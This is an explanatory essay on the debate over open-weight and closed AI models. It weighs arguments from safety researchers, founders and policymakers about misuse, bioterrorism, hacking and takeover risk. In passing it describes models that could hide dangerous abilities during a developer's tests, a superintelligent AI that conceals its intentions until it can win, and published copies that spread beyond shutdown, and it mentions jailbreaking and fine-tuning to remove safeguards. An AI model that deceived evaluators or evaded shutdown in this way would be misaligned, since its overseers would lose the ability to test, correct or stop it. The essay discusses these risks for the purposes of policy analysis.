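# Open and closed AI models: why views on openness do not follow views on AI risk

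## What is an open model, and which camps disagree about it?

Once trained, an AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training a model takes specialist staff, huge amounts of data and more computing power than most organisations can afford. Running it takes only the file, fairly ordinary software and suitable hardware. Anyone with a copy of the weights can therefore use the model without having paid to train it, and the dispute over open and closed AI is mostly about who should be able to get a copy.

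### What each kind of release lets an outsider do

A closed model stays on machines controlled by its developer or a licensed host. Outsiders use it through a website or through an API (a programming interface) that connects it to their own software. Sometimes they can also fine-tune it (train it further on their own examples to change its behaviour), but only on the developer's terms. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, says outsiders can do little to audit such a model if the developer is not forthcoming. Developers keep some closed models for internal use only.

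An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Users can run it on their own machines, fine-tune it on private data, train away behaviour that the developer put in, study its inner workings and share the result, all without an account that somebody could close. Some of the demand comes from institutions whose data must stay in the country, a need that OpenAI cited when it published weights in 2025. Hardware limits which models people can run, so many users cannot use the most capable ones. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best model that fits on one server is ten points below the top score on a common capability index, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor is twenty-three points below.

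Open-source AI, in the strict sense, requires more than releasing the weights. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in 2024. It requires developers to release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and a full account of the training data that would let a skilled person build a substantially equivalent system. The account must explain where the data came from, how the developer selected, labelled and filtered them, and where others can obtain any that are public or for sale. Data that the developer cannot share need only be described. Someone who has only the weights can use and alter a model, but cannot recreate it or find out in any detail what data it was trained on.

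Very few developers go that far. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none came with the account of the data, although a public consortium in Switzerland has released the weights, data and training code of a national model. Licences often fall short as well. CSET gives the example of Meta's Llama 2, whose weights can be downloaded but whose terms of use are too restrictive for it to count as "open source". Companies and newspapers use the term anyway. Michael Frank, in *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI*, defends this usage because most users want low cost, control and room to customise, none of which requires rebuilding the model. His argument is fair for a start-up choosing software, but less so for a researcher who wants to know whether a model's training data included, say, virology papers.

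### Why publication is final

A company can retire a closed model, patch it, or cut off a customer who abuses it, because every request passes through machines the company controls. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up this control, since copies spread to computers it cannot see. It can publish a corrected version if it later finds a flaw, but it cannot make anybody switch. Its licence may forbid harmful uses but, as CSET observes, some people will break it. People can also get past the model's built-in safeguards, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a review of policy on open-weight models, lists fine-tuning and jailbreaking (phrasing a request to get round a refusal) as ways to do so.

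OpenAI faced this problem in July 2025, when it postponed an open-weight release to run more safety tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes Aidan Clark, who led research at OpenAI, explaining the delay: "This one can't be deprecated." (Deprecating a model means withdrawing it from service.) A developer can always release a model's weights later but can't take them back once they are out. That is a reason to test first, but it doesn't show that any particular model is too dangerous to release. CSET notes that some people who favour opening today's models may oppose opening more capable ones later.

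### Weights, developers and speed

People who call themselves "pro-open" may mean that developers should publish weights, that many organisations should be able to develop advanced AI, or that development should go fast. Someone can hold one of these views without holding the others.

Having a model's weights is not enough to make anyone a leading AI developer. CSET points out that the company that trained the model keeps most of the know-how, and most of those who download it lack the computing power, data and staff to train a rival. Even if open-weight models were common, only a handful of organisations might still be able to build the next one.

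Views on openness also do not follow from views on how fast AI should progress. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2016) asked separately whether openness speeds up AI progress and whether faster progress is good. He thought that a single laboratory choosing to share its work probably speeds up progress, since others can build on it. But requiring everyone to share might slow progress, because firms that cannot profit from their discoveries have less reason to fund research. So someone who wants AI as soon as possible could have grounds to oppose compulsory openness.

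Scott Alexander, a blogger who has written about AI risk for more than a decade, gives different answers to these questions in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, from August 2026. He fears that a superintelligent AI could take control from humanity, but he is neutral on open weights and would not spend political effort on banning them now. He finds a world in which anyone with a downloaded model could run their own leading laboratory scarier than the present one. The essay takes no direct position on speed, though his remark that preparing for a takeover attempt could take years of research suggests he is in no hurry.

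### The early dispute over OpenAI

When OpenAI began in December 2015, its founders treated the three questions almost as one. Fortune (2015) reported that the new non-profit would encourage its researchers to publish their papers and code and would share its patents. Its co-chairs, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, told the journalist Steven Levy that they wanted many AIs, spread among many people. Altman expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence one day and said that it would then be open source and usable by everyone. To the worry that a villain might use it, he answered that most people are good and that many AIs together would hold back the occasional bad actor, whereas nothing could hold back a single AI vastly more powerful than the rest.

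Alexander objected within a week, in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI for as long as safety requires, and Dr. Amoral, who skips the testing and so moves faster. Dr. Good hopes the best researchers will join the careful side and give it a lead, but publication destroys that lead because Dr. Amoral can download the plans and turn on the AI while Dr. Good is still testing. The argument assumes that AI may go from feeble to superhuman very quickly (a "hard takeoff") and that controlling such an AI is difficult. Alexander conceded that if progress is slow and control is easy, openness is useful because it stops anyone from gaining too much power through sole possession of AI.

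He thought that benefit too small to justify the risk. A government could break up a company that gained power slowly. If a company gained power too fast for any government to react, that would be a hard takeoff, the scenario in which publishing is most dangerous. He said less about a state monopoly, observing only that the United States had mostly failed to press its advantage when it alone had nuclear weapons.

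On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the rival laboratory DeepMind, sent a link to the essay to Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, and called OpenAI's approach "actually very dangerous". Internal Tech Emails' *Demis Hassabis emails Elon Musk* (2026) reproduces the exchange from court records. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Musk that it would make sense to become less open as AI came closer. He wrote that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and that sharing the science was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup". In its quarrel with Musk, OpenAI has since cited Sutskever's exchange with him as evidence that its mission never implied publishing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. That may have been the private understanding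 by January, but Altman had told Levy something different a few weeks before.

In his paper later in 2016, Bostrom gave arguments for both sides. He argued that open development would make the race between developers closer. If making an AI safe took six months of extra work after everything else was finished, a developer with rivals right behind it might have to skip that work or lose its lead. But a closer race would also make it harder for one small group to capture the benefits of AI. Bostrom doubted Altman's hope that many AIs would keep one another in check, because if they all descended from the same published code, they might all share the same flaw.

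OpenAI became less open in stages. In its 2018 charter, it warned that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing. It released the weights of its language model GPT-2 in 2019 but withheld those of GPT-3. After GPT-4 launched in March 2023, Sutskever said of the early policy, "Flat out, we were wrong," in an interview quoted by Fortune (2023). He predicted that within a few years it would be obvious to everyone that open-sourcing AI was unwise. In a talk recorded in Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), he granted that openness prevents power from concentrating in the hands of those who build AI, but he still thought it irresponsible to open-source the powerful models to come.

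OpenAI considered competition as well as safety. In October 2022 Altman had proposed to its board that it publish the weights of a model about as capable as GPT-3, which people could run at home, in order to keep the number of developers down. According to an email from the same court case, quoted by Simon Willison (2026), the release would discourage others from publishing similar models, and it "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded". OpenAI did not release such a model then. Early in 2025 Altman said he thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" over open source (Willison, 2026), and that August OpenAI published its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 (Fortune, 2025). A year later it joined more than a hundred companies in signing an open letter supporting open weights.

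Alexander has also revised his view. In 2026 he wrote that he and the other early critics had not yet known how important computing power and the scale of training would be. They had pictured AI as a set of algorithms that could leak, so that anyone who obtained them could be a leading laboratory.

Bostrom used a simple model to show how open research can reduce a large team's advantage over a lone researcher. The model assumes that building an AI takes *k* key ideas, and that each researcher finds any given idea at a rate *r* per year. A researcher working alone for *y* years finds each idea with probability *p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*), and all of them with probability *p*^*k*. A team of *n* finds each with probability *q* = 1 − e^(−*rny*), so it is (*q*/*p*)^*k* times as likely to find them all. If a lone researcher has a 9.5 per cent chance of finding each idea, a team of ten has a 63 per cent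 chance, and if the AI needs three ideas, the team is about 290 times as likely to succeed. If open research has already supplied two of the three, the team is only about seven times as likely to succeed. Publication therefore narrows the gap greatly when ideas are scarce, but the owners of the largest data centres stay ahead when computing power is scarce. In 2016 Bostrom thought it unclear which would be the bottleneck.

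Alexander's explanation fits OpenAI's account that it realised in 2017 it would need billions of dollars' worth of computing. But the explanation is a little generous to the critics. *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2016) had answered Alexander's original essay within three months by tying the first human-level AI to large-scale computing. The 2015 essay itself gave its character Dr. Amoral a supercomputer, so Alexander had foreseen the need for a big machine but had not thought it would be hard to get.

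### The camps

Four groups appear throughout this argument. Pause advocates want companies to stop developing frontier models, the most capable of their time, until someone can show that the work is safe. A halt would not affect weights already in circulation. Safety-minded staff at closed labs also take catastrophe seriously, but would prefer careful companies to build the technology and keep control of it, much as Sutskever argued in 2023. Sceptics think catastrophe is far-fetched. Frank, for example, calls the belief that language models could cause it a niche view even within Silicon Valley. Accelerationists want AI developed as fast as possible and think that restraint does more harm than it prevents.

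While the US government was gathering opinions on open weights after an executive order of October 2023, CSET warned that dividing people into two camps, for and against open models, is "an oversimplification". Even two beliefs, each of which a person can accept or reject, allow four positions. People also start from different priorities, including research, national security, oversight, safety and the distribution of power in the industry, and those who share a priority can still disagree. One person who puts safety first may want open models because more people can look for faults in them, while another may want them closed because criminals can remove the safeguards.

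| | Favours openness | Opposes it, at least for some models |
|---|---|---|
| **Fears a catastrophe** | Elon Musk in December 2015. He had called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes" and wanted it widespread, as Slate Star Codex reported. | The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. For some highly capable models, it argued in a passage that CSET quotes, the risks of release may be extreme enough to outweigh the benefits. |
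| **Does not argue from catastrophe** | Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. He rated the dangers of proprietary AI well above any "imagined catastrophe" from misuse of open models, in a statement that CSET quotes. | Parts of the Trump administration. They lean against open weights because of rivalry with China, according to Astral Codex Ten, but have not asked for a full ban. |

The entry for the Trump administration is the weakest. Alexander names no official, and the placement is based on the officials' stated reason, which is China, though some of them may also fear a catastrophe. Alexander himself belongs in the top row but in neither column. Musk's entry dates from a time when openness meant publishing research and code more than weights, and within weeks he had agreed that OpenAI should become less open. But he was not alone in his view. In *Clopen AI*, Viktoriya Krakovna (2016)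 wrote in August that people working on AI safety disagreed about openness, and that many people were "justifiably afraid" of leaving AGI and the choice of its values in a few hands.

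## Why do some people who fear an AI catastrophe accept or defend open weights?

Most AI safety organisations have stayed neutral about open weights. Alexander, who is neutral himself, wrote in Astral Codex Ten that he knew of none that made opposing them the centre of its campaigning. People who stay neutral can have quite different beliefs. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, thinks that some dangerous releases would probably lower the total risk, but he will not campaign for them. Alexander expects open weights to lead to some smaller disaster and then a ban, and would rather wait for that than oppose them now. Committed defenders want weights published. The best known is Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, who sees open models as a check on a closed race to superintelligence.

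### Greenblatt's estimate

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in the spring of 2025, it said it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with a basic technical education make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Greenblatt (2025), in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, thought that other companies had reached that level or soon would, and asked how bad it would be if someone published the weights of such a model.

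Greenblatt estimated that these releases would kill around 100,000 more people a year, on average, than keeping such models closed behind good safeguards. Most years would pass without a disaster, and nearly all the expected deaths come from a small chance of a very large pandemic. Covid-19 killed around 30 million people, he reasoned, and the releases would raise the yearly chance of something similar by "somewhat more than 0.1%".

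Those figures do not quite fit together. A 0.1 per cent chance of 30 million deaths comes to 30,000 a year. To reach 100,000, either the added chance has to be about 0.33 per cent, or one extra pandemic every 300 years, or the average pandemic has to kill 100 million. Greenblatt may have meant something like the latter, since he says that a few extreme events account for much of the expected toll, but he does not spell it out. The threefold gap matters less because he also calls the estimate quite uncertain. It depends heavily on how many even slightly competent bioterrorists there are, and on whether an early, much-publicised attack would inspire others.

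Even so, Greenblatt put the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, valuing a life at $1 million to $10 million. To offset that, publishing the weights would have to make GDP 0.1 to 1 per cent higher than selling access to the same model would, and he doubted that it would. If pandemics were the only large risk, he would count the releases as harmful.

He changes the verdict because of the harm he expects from AI later. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30 per cent, and expects AI to kill perhaps 20 per cent of humanity on average, through takeover and other causes. Open weights could reduce that toll by helping researchers outside the AI companies work on safety, and by showing the public what AI can do. He thinks wider awareness would also make it harder for a few people to use AI to carry out a coup.

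Greenblatt does not say how much open weights would reduce takeover risk, but on his figures a very small reduction would be enough to outweigh the deaths they cause. Twenty per cent of eight billion people is 1.6 billion. If a year of releases killed 100,000 people, it would save as many lives as it took by cutting that toll by one part in 16,000, from 20 per cent to about 19.999 per cent. Any noticeable help to safety research would be enough. But an equally small increase in the risk would double the harm, and Greenblatt concedes that open weights probably also help outsiders make AI more capable, which he considers bad on balance. The conclusion therefore depends on whether open weights raise or lower takeover risk, which nobody has measured.

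Commenters on Greenblatt's post gave reasons to think open weights might raise the risk of catastrophe. A government such as North Korea's, which probably could not train a frontier model from scratch, might be able to fine-tune a published one for weapons work. A dangerous model might also hide its abilities during the developer's tests. If the developer then published it, copies could spread and keep themselves running, and nobody could shut them all down.

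Greenblatt called the deaths in his estimate "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit, and said that a company that made such a release on its own authority would be acting aggressively. He would not campaign for it. But he thought that people worried mainly about takeover should not campaign against it either, since the release was probably good from their point of view and open weights have many supporters. He preferred that they hold companies to their promises. If a company publishes a model above the danger level at which its own policy forbids release, he thought they should say that it broke its policy rather than that the release did more harm than good.

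He also wanted the companies to reduce the harm, for example by removing virology from the training data. He guessed this might cut the risk to a half or a third of its original level, although a terrorist could retrain the model on that material. Firms that make DNA to order could do more by screening what customers ask for and checking who they are, which he thought could remove most of the risk at this level of capability.

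Greenblatt thought open weights would probably become harmful once models could speed up AI research significantly, perhaps making progress in algorithms 1.5 times as fast, or could copy themselves and keep running without human help. He thought the same, with slightly less confidence, about models that could significantly speed up research into new bioweapons. He also objected to any release that revealed important training methods the developer's main rivals did not know. He thought open weights would bring smaller benefits if AI companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models, or if governments and companies were likely to handle the later risks well.

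Even above those levels, Greenblatt was unsure that campaigning would be worthwhile, because he guessed that large companies and governments would stop publishing of their own accord. That guess now looks less safe. In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos and warned that the spread of the model's hacking abilities could have severe effects. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Nathan Lambert (2026), who writes about open models, judges that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, reached that level within months. Hacking is not one of Greenblatt's thresholds, but GLM-5.3's developer evidently did not see Anthropic's warning as a reason to keep its own weights private.

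### Safety research that needs the weights

Much of Greenblatt's case depends on three things that researchers can do with weights but not through an API. They can fine-tune the model in any way they like, for example to see whether harmful behaviour comes back after a developer has trained it away. They can work with a version that does not refuse requests. They can also examine the model's activations, the numbers that pass through it while it works on an answer, for signs of what it is computing, instead of judging it only by what it writes.

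Researchers at EleutherAI, which began in 2020 as a group of volunteers trying to build an open equivalent of GPT-3, made this case years earlier. In a 2021 post, *Why Release a Large Language Model?*, its co-founder Connor Leahy argued that publishing one would be good for AI safety on balance, because safety researchers needed such models to study and companies would go on building them anyway. He was defending openness, whereas Greenblatt only declines to oppose it. Leahy's argument did not commit him to defending every later model, and he has since become a prominent campaigner against building superintelligence.

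This kind of research can require more than a model's finished weights, as EleutherAI's later work shows. Its Pythia models, from 2023, range from 70 million to 12 billion weights. The group trained them on public data in a known order and saved 154 copies of each at different points in training. Researchers can therefore see when a model began to reproduce a memorized passage and check what data it had been trained on by then. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists Pythia among the models released with their data and code as well as their weights. Pythia therefore supports the case for open-source AI in the strict sense better than the case for most of what companies now publish.

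The most damaging reply to Greenblatt was that safety researchers rarely use the largest open models. One commenter looked for safety research that used the weights of R1 and V3, large models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and found little. Researchers were instead using models with 8 billion or 32 billion weights, including a small one trained to imitate R1. If so, developers could keep publishing small models, which take longer to become dangerous, and hold back the largest without losing much research. The commenter argued that removing biology from a small model's training data also costs less, because customers who care about biology mostly use the large ones.

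Another comment answered that people did use a 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama, that models of that size could come quite close to the frontier, and that researchers would probably move to bigger ones. Both commenters expected the large models to become more useful, the first because the software for working with them would improve. Still, this mid-2025 exchange weakens Greenblatt's argument as it applies to the most dangerous models. The estimated deaths come from models capable enough to help an amateur make a bioweapon. Research on much smaller models is a reason to publish those models, but it can't also be counted as a benefit of publishing the large ones.

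Some safety researchers work on open models because they expect dangerous ones to appear regardless of objections. Stephen Casper argued in his talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models: Wonderful, Terrible & Inevitable* that taking AI safety seriously means taking the risks of open weights seriously. Hedlin (2026) proposes a policy from a similar starting point in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. Most of the capable open models are Chinese, so Hedlin wants the United States to make developing safer ones a national priority rather than leave the field to China. Someone who expects powerful open-weight models to exist can hold either position without thinking the world is better off with them.

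### Alexander's case for waiting

Alexander's neutrality rests much more on timing and politics. He first considers the risk of an AI takeover. Nobody yet knows how to align AI (make it reliably do what people intend), so he does not think open models are disrupting a situation that the big companies have under control. If the companies do learn to align AI, he expects their models to be about six months ahead of the best open ones. Those months would give people and the safe AIs time to warn of the danger and prepare for it.

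Misuse troubles him more. His theory of how governments behave, drawn partly from the September 11 attacks and Covid, is that people resent any sacrifice to prepare for a disaster, then demand drastic action once one has begun. He therefore thinks campaigners should focus on dangers where the first warning would come too late. Takeover is one of these, because a superintelligent AI would hide its intentions until it was sure of winning. He doesn't put hacking in this group. Criminals might do billions of dollars of damage, but he thinks a government would ban open weights long before the internet collapsed.

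Alexander applies the same reasoning to bioterrorism, though less comfortably. Most bioterrorists are bad at it. In Wikipedia's list of attacks by people not acting for a state, the median number of deaths is zero. Alexander argues that AI will make such people twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so that, for example, someone's anthrax letters kill two people instead of one. He expects that increase to make the government panic and ban everything.

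The weakest step is the assumption that a small attack will come before a very large one. Alexander himself raises the main objection, that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so quickly, that nobody may attempt an attack while AI is still only a modest help. Suppose that attacks serious enough to alarm a government happen at random, once every two years on average, and that open models take a year to go from doubling an attacker's effect to multiplying it a thousandfold. The chance of getting through that year without a warning is e^(−0.5), or 61 per cent. With an average of four such attacks a year, it would be 2 per cent. Alexander answers that AI will make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly, and that hacking will have alarmed people anyway. The first claim may well be right, but he gives no evidence for it.

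His own statistic also weakens his argument, because if the typical attack kills nobody, one twice as effective would also kill nobody, and the government may never hear of it. Investigators would also have to discover that the attacker had used an open model, which can run offline without leaving a record at any company.

A warning can also lead to a ban too late for the ban to help. Mcmurchie (2026), in *You can't patch yesterday's AI*, points out that better safeguards on future models may do nothing about dangerous abilities in models already released. Attackers need time to find a model, learn to use it and prepare. By the time the first anthrax letters arrive, developers may have published a much stronger model, and a ban would not remove it from anyone's computer. For Alexander's plan to work, the ban has to come before the very dangerous model is released, which could be well before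 anyone uses it in an attack.

The harms from hacking so far seem to be building up gradually, as Alexander expected. In October 2026, software companies had to deal with a rush of newly disclosed critical flaws, an episode known as "Black October". Lambert took this as a sign that the cyber risks of AI had begun to materialise. A few weeks earlier, he had written that little had visibly changed since the release of GLM-5.3, and that even if Mythos itself had leaked, cyberattacks would have increased without any sudden leap in risk. By the end of October he mostly stood by this, but said he was nervous. The pattern in hacking is weak evidence about bioterrorism, which is attempted far less often and has no equivalent of a software patch for people already infected.

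Governments also don't always react to the first harm as he expects. In his talk, Casper said that nonconsensual intimate deepfakes, including some of children, were becoming one of the first ways AI does widespread and devastating damage. He cited the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, which has found that people who generate sexual abuse images of children prefer open models because the models work offline, where the images are hard to detect. Yet Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, so it may take a much worse disaster than two deaths from anthrax to bring about a ban.

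That decision does support another part of Alexander's case, that fighting open weights now would use up all of safety advocates' goodwill and still fail. He wants them to state their prediction honestly and take no action on it, though they may still support good policies that happen to restrict open weights if they admit the effect. He also agrees with supporters of open weights that if AI becomes central to the economy, people who own their models will be freer than people who rent them on a company's terms. He believes these supporters deserve a chance to show that they can prevent even the smaller disasters, but he would be shocked if they managed it.

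### Stopping the frontier without banning open weights

Alexander would wait partly because he has other uses for political effort. danielms (2026) would use it to stop frontier development. *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, a LessWrong post from November 2026, argues that the greatest danger is recursive self-improvement, in which AIs build ever more powerful successors until nobody can contain them. danielms thinks governments must stop frontier development to prevent this, and supports a bill in Congress that would pause it. In danielms's view, they need not ban open weights, because today's open models are not capable enough to improve themselves in this way, and the organisations that might try lack the computing power. danielms believes the leading companies' internal models are far ahead of open ones in AI research, and that the gap is probably widening.

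The author discloses working for a company that serves open-weight models. The argument is still sound within its limits, but a halt would change the facts it relies on. If only today's leading companies had to stop, developers of open models would catch up and could then overtake them, so a lasting halt would have to bind those developers too. It could forbid anyone to train a model beyond a certain level while leaving people free to publish and use weaker ones.

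Malo Bourgon heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. He told a Canadian parliamentary committee, according to openparliament.ca, that publishing ever more powerful models forever could make the world unstable and impossible to control. But he also said developers should open-source every model they can that does not carry such risks. The Italian programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo, who writes as antirez, strongly believes that AI may soon be very dangerous, but he calls open weights the mildest of the risks. He expects the first serious accident to happen inside a frontier laboratory, while staff are testing a new model or using one more powerful than they realise.

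A more radical proposal would use open weights to slow the race down. In *An open letter to Dario*, Gold (2026) asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to support a law requiring companies to publish the weights of any model they offer to the public. This might work by reducing profits and therefore research, as in Bostrom's argument about compulsory sharing. Greenblatt speculates about a similar effect in a footnote. However, Gold's law would not cover models that a company keeps for its own use. A company could comply by withholding its best model from the public and using it to build the next one, which is the danger that worries danielms most.

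### Buterin and defensive acceleration

Buterin (2023) set out a broader theory of which technologies to favour in *My techno-optimism*, a response to a manifesto in which the investor Marc Andreessen called for faster technological progress with few reservations. Buterin agreed that technology could make the future far better than the present, but argued that its direction matters as well as its speed, and that companies seeking profit will not find the right direction by themselves. He described accelerationists as seeing humanity running from danger towards utopia. He also saw danger behind, but thought that the road ahead divides and that some of the branches are bad.

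Vitalik Buterin's programme, defensive acceleration or d/acc, aims to speed up technologies that help people protect themselves, such as clean indoor air and secure software, especially those that don't need a central authority to run them. Open weights fit the decentralised part of this better than the defensive part. Anyone can run a downloaded model without permission, but a model that is good at finding flaws in software can help attackers as well as defenders. A supporter of d/acc therefore has to show that a given release helps defenders more than attackers.

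Buterin wants power spread out partly because a small lead in AI could grow. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that runs a podcast about AI risk, he said that if every AI grows exponentially at the same rate, one that starts 10 per cent ahead stays 10 per cent ahead. But if growth gets faster as AIs become more capable, the leader pulls away. For illustration, if each AI's capability *x* grows at the rate *x*², and two rivals start at 1.1 and 1, the leader is about 22 per cent ahead after half a unit of time. After nine-tenths of a unit, it is eleven times as capable, at 110 to its rival's 10. In the worst case he describes, whoever first makes a sudden breakthrough uses it to find all the others and takes over.

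If growth is so explosive that the leading developer could pull away from everyone else, people who fear a takeover have a reason to dislike any developer having a secret lead. They have a weaker reason to rely on open weights, because people who download a model several months behind the frontier would fall behind too. Publication could prevent the leader from pulling away only if it came early enough and the people who downloaded the weights had enough computing power to keep up.

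Buterin returned to the subject in November 2026, in reply to Alexander. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) had criticised the idea that safety-minded companies and employees should simply stop work and raise the alarm. His first choice, Plan A, is a worldwide pause. If that fails, he would fall back on Plan C, in which the companies that care most about safety get as far ahead as they can and pause together when AI is close to superintelligence. They then use their lead to do safety research, and release the result just before less careful rivals overtake them.

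In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) replied that this amounts to much the same thing as a cruder plan for America to win the race, because in both, people who believe they are the good side build the dangerous technology first. He asked what would happen if everyone followed the same rule. His answer, as summarised in EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), was that several groups might each see the others' speed or weaker safeguards as a threat, even if all of them claimed to be protecting the public. Alexander responded that he too would much prefer a pause agreed by everyone, including governments (quoted in Pace, 2026, *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*).

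Alexander's two positions from 2026 are also in some tension. In August he counted on the gap between closed and open models to provide a warning. In October he wanted the safest companies to spend their lead on research before releasing anything. If their closest rival publishes its weights, the gap and the lead are the same few months, so anything that helps open models catch up leaves less time for the warning and the research.

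Buterin, by contrast, would like the gap to shrink. According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), he argued that published weights could reduce the closed laboratories' advantage and give more people access to defensive tools. In his essay, he expresses sympathy for open-weight laboratories in China and elsewhere, and rejects the label "distillation attackers", which critics use for developers that train models on the outputs of American ones. He also suggested a "transparent sandbox" as another way to prevent a monopoly. Several jurisdictions would each hold part of a model's weights, so no single organisation would have them all and nobody could download the model.

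## Why do others who fear a catastrophe want limits on open weights?

Buterin favours published weights partly because he fears that one closed laboratory could outpace everyone else. Dan Hendrycks, who directs a research non-profit called the Center for AI Safety, shares that fear but proposes a different remedy. He wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They want several responsible states to hold the most dangerous models, each able to sabotage a rival's bid for dominance, and they want terrorists to have none. They accept that publishing weights has clear benefits and can help safety research, but they reject any commitment to publish every model regardless of what it can do.

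### What a release changes

A company that keeps its model on its own machines can hinder someone who wants to build a biological weapon by checking who its customers are, training the model to refuse, filtering questions and answers, and watching for suspicious patterns of use. Hendrycks and colleagues report that some systems withstood tens of thousands of attempts to get round such defences before one succeeded. Anyone who downloads the weights avoids the identity checks and filters, because those run on the company's machines. They can also train the model to stop refusing, or fine-tune it to add abilities that the developer left out. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel note in *Can open weight models ever be safe* that people can adapt published weights to almost any purpose, from customer service to an automated cyberattack.

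A company that runs a model on its own servers also learns from attempts to abuse it, while the developer of a model with published weights may not hear of an attack until after it has happened.

A developer can't recall a model's weights once they are published, so it has to judge the model's dangers before release. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that this judgement can go out of date, because people find ways to make a model more capable after its release. A model might pass a test for dangerous abilities in March and fail it in December, after somebody has built better tools around it.

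Publishing a model's weights also gives attackers and defenders access on the same day. In *The Once And Future Fable #5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that defenders need the better model first. For example, if the maintainers of an important piece of software need ninety days to find and patch its flaws, and criminals need thirty days to exploit them, giving both groups the model at once leaves the criminals sixty days to attack. If the maintainers get it sixty days early, the criminals have none. A company can arrange this head start for a closed model, but it has to choose the right defenders, and those it overlooks don't benefit. Mowshowitz adds that attackers used to be short of talent, because most skilled people don't want to be criminals, and that AI makes up for the shortage.

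Published weights cannot be recalled, which matters for loss of control as well as misuse, because a published model might turn out to pursue goals of its own. Publication could also make it harder to stop AI development. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by the governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), warns that the spread of models able to help with AI research would let more organisations work at the frontier. Governments that wanted a pause would then have more developers to persuade or compel.

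That warning is weak for today's open models because, as CSET points out, weights alone do not make anyone a leading developer. It is strong for models close to automating AI research, because a model that could do most of the research itself would supply the staff a developer lacks, though not the chips.

### Which models to hold back

Hendrycks and colleagues call it irresponsible to release the weights of any model that can create weapons of mass destruction. They propose an international ban on publishing models as good at virology as an expert, and compare the ban to the Biological Weapons Convention. They argue that rival states might agree because none of them gains if terrorists can engineer a pathogen.

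Hendrycks and colleagues think that publishing a dangerous model's weights may be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower, because terrorists are much more likely than a superpower to make bioweapons. They do not try to keep every dangerous model secret from China. Securing weights against the best state spies would take American companies years and might require them to drive out many of their Chinese researchers, who make up a double-digit percentage of the research staff at most of these companies. Hendrycks and colleagues also expect restrictions to work only for a time, which they think governments should use to stockpile protective equipment and strengthen critical infrastructure.

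Elizabeth Seger and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a 2023 paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI. They concluded that developers should not open-source some highly capable models that were likely to appear soon, "at least not initially". But they gave more attention than *Superintelligence Strategy* does to what the world would lose if those models stayed closed. They listed outside oversight, faster progress and less centralised control as benefits of openness, and looked for other ways to obtain them, including ways to share a model without publishing it. *Superintelligence Strategy* also provides for vetted access, such as for virologists, but mainly as a safeguard against misuse.

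The alternatives replace some benefits of openness better than others. A company could give approved safety researchers the kinds of access that Greenblatt's case for openness depends on, but it would still choose the researchers and could end their access. Such an arrangement makes nobody independent of the company, so it does little for people who value openness as a way to decentralise control. A later proposal, *Beyond the Binary*, would tie the degree of openness to how safe a developer has shown its model to be.

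Any such line also has to bind developers who would rather cross it. Mowshowitz argues in *AI #179 Part 2* that no law can deal with catastrophic risks while letting anyone publish any model, whatever happens. That is a little too strong, because a law could reduce the danger from open models without restricting any release by making DNA manufacturers screen their orders, as Greenblatt suggested. But it would not protect against a model that was dangerous in a way the screening did not cover, and by then the government would have given up its power to keep that model private.

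### Amodei's statement of July 2026

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration considered action against Chinese open models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the release set off an industry campaign to defend open weights, centred on Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Anthropic did not sign the letter, and some people accused the company of wanting a ban to protect its business.

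Dario Amodei answered on 27 July in a statement on Anthropic's website. "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models," he wrote. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, because they cost nothing beyond the computing power to run them and are useful to businesses, developers and researchers.

He worries most that authoritarian governments, above all China's, will build more powerful models than the United States has. These governments could use them to gain permanent military superiority or to repress their own people more deeply than before. He thinks it does not matter whether such models are open. He suggested that the most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and its security ministry.

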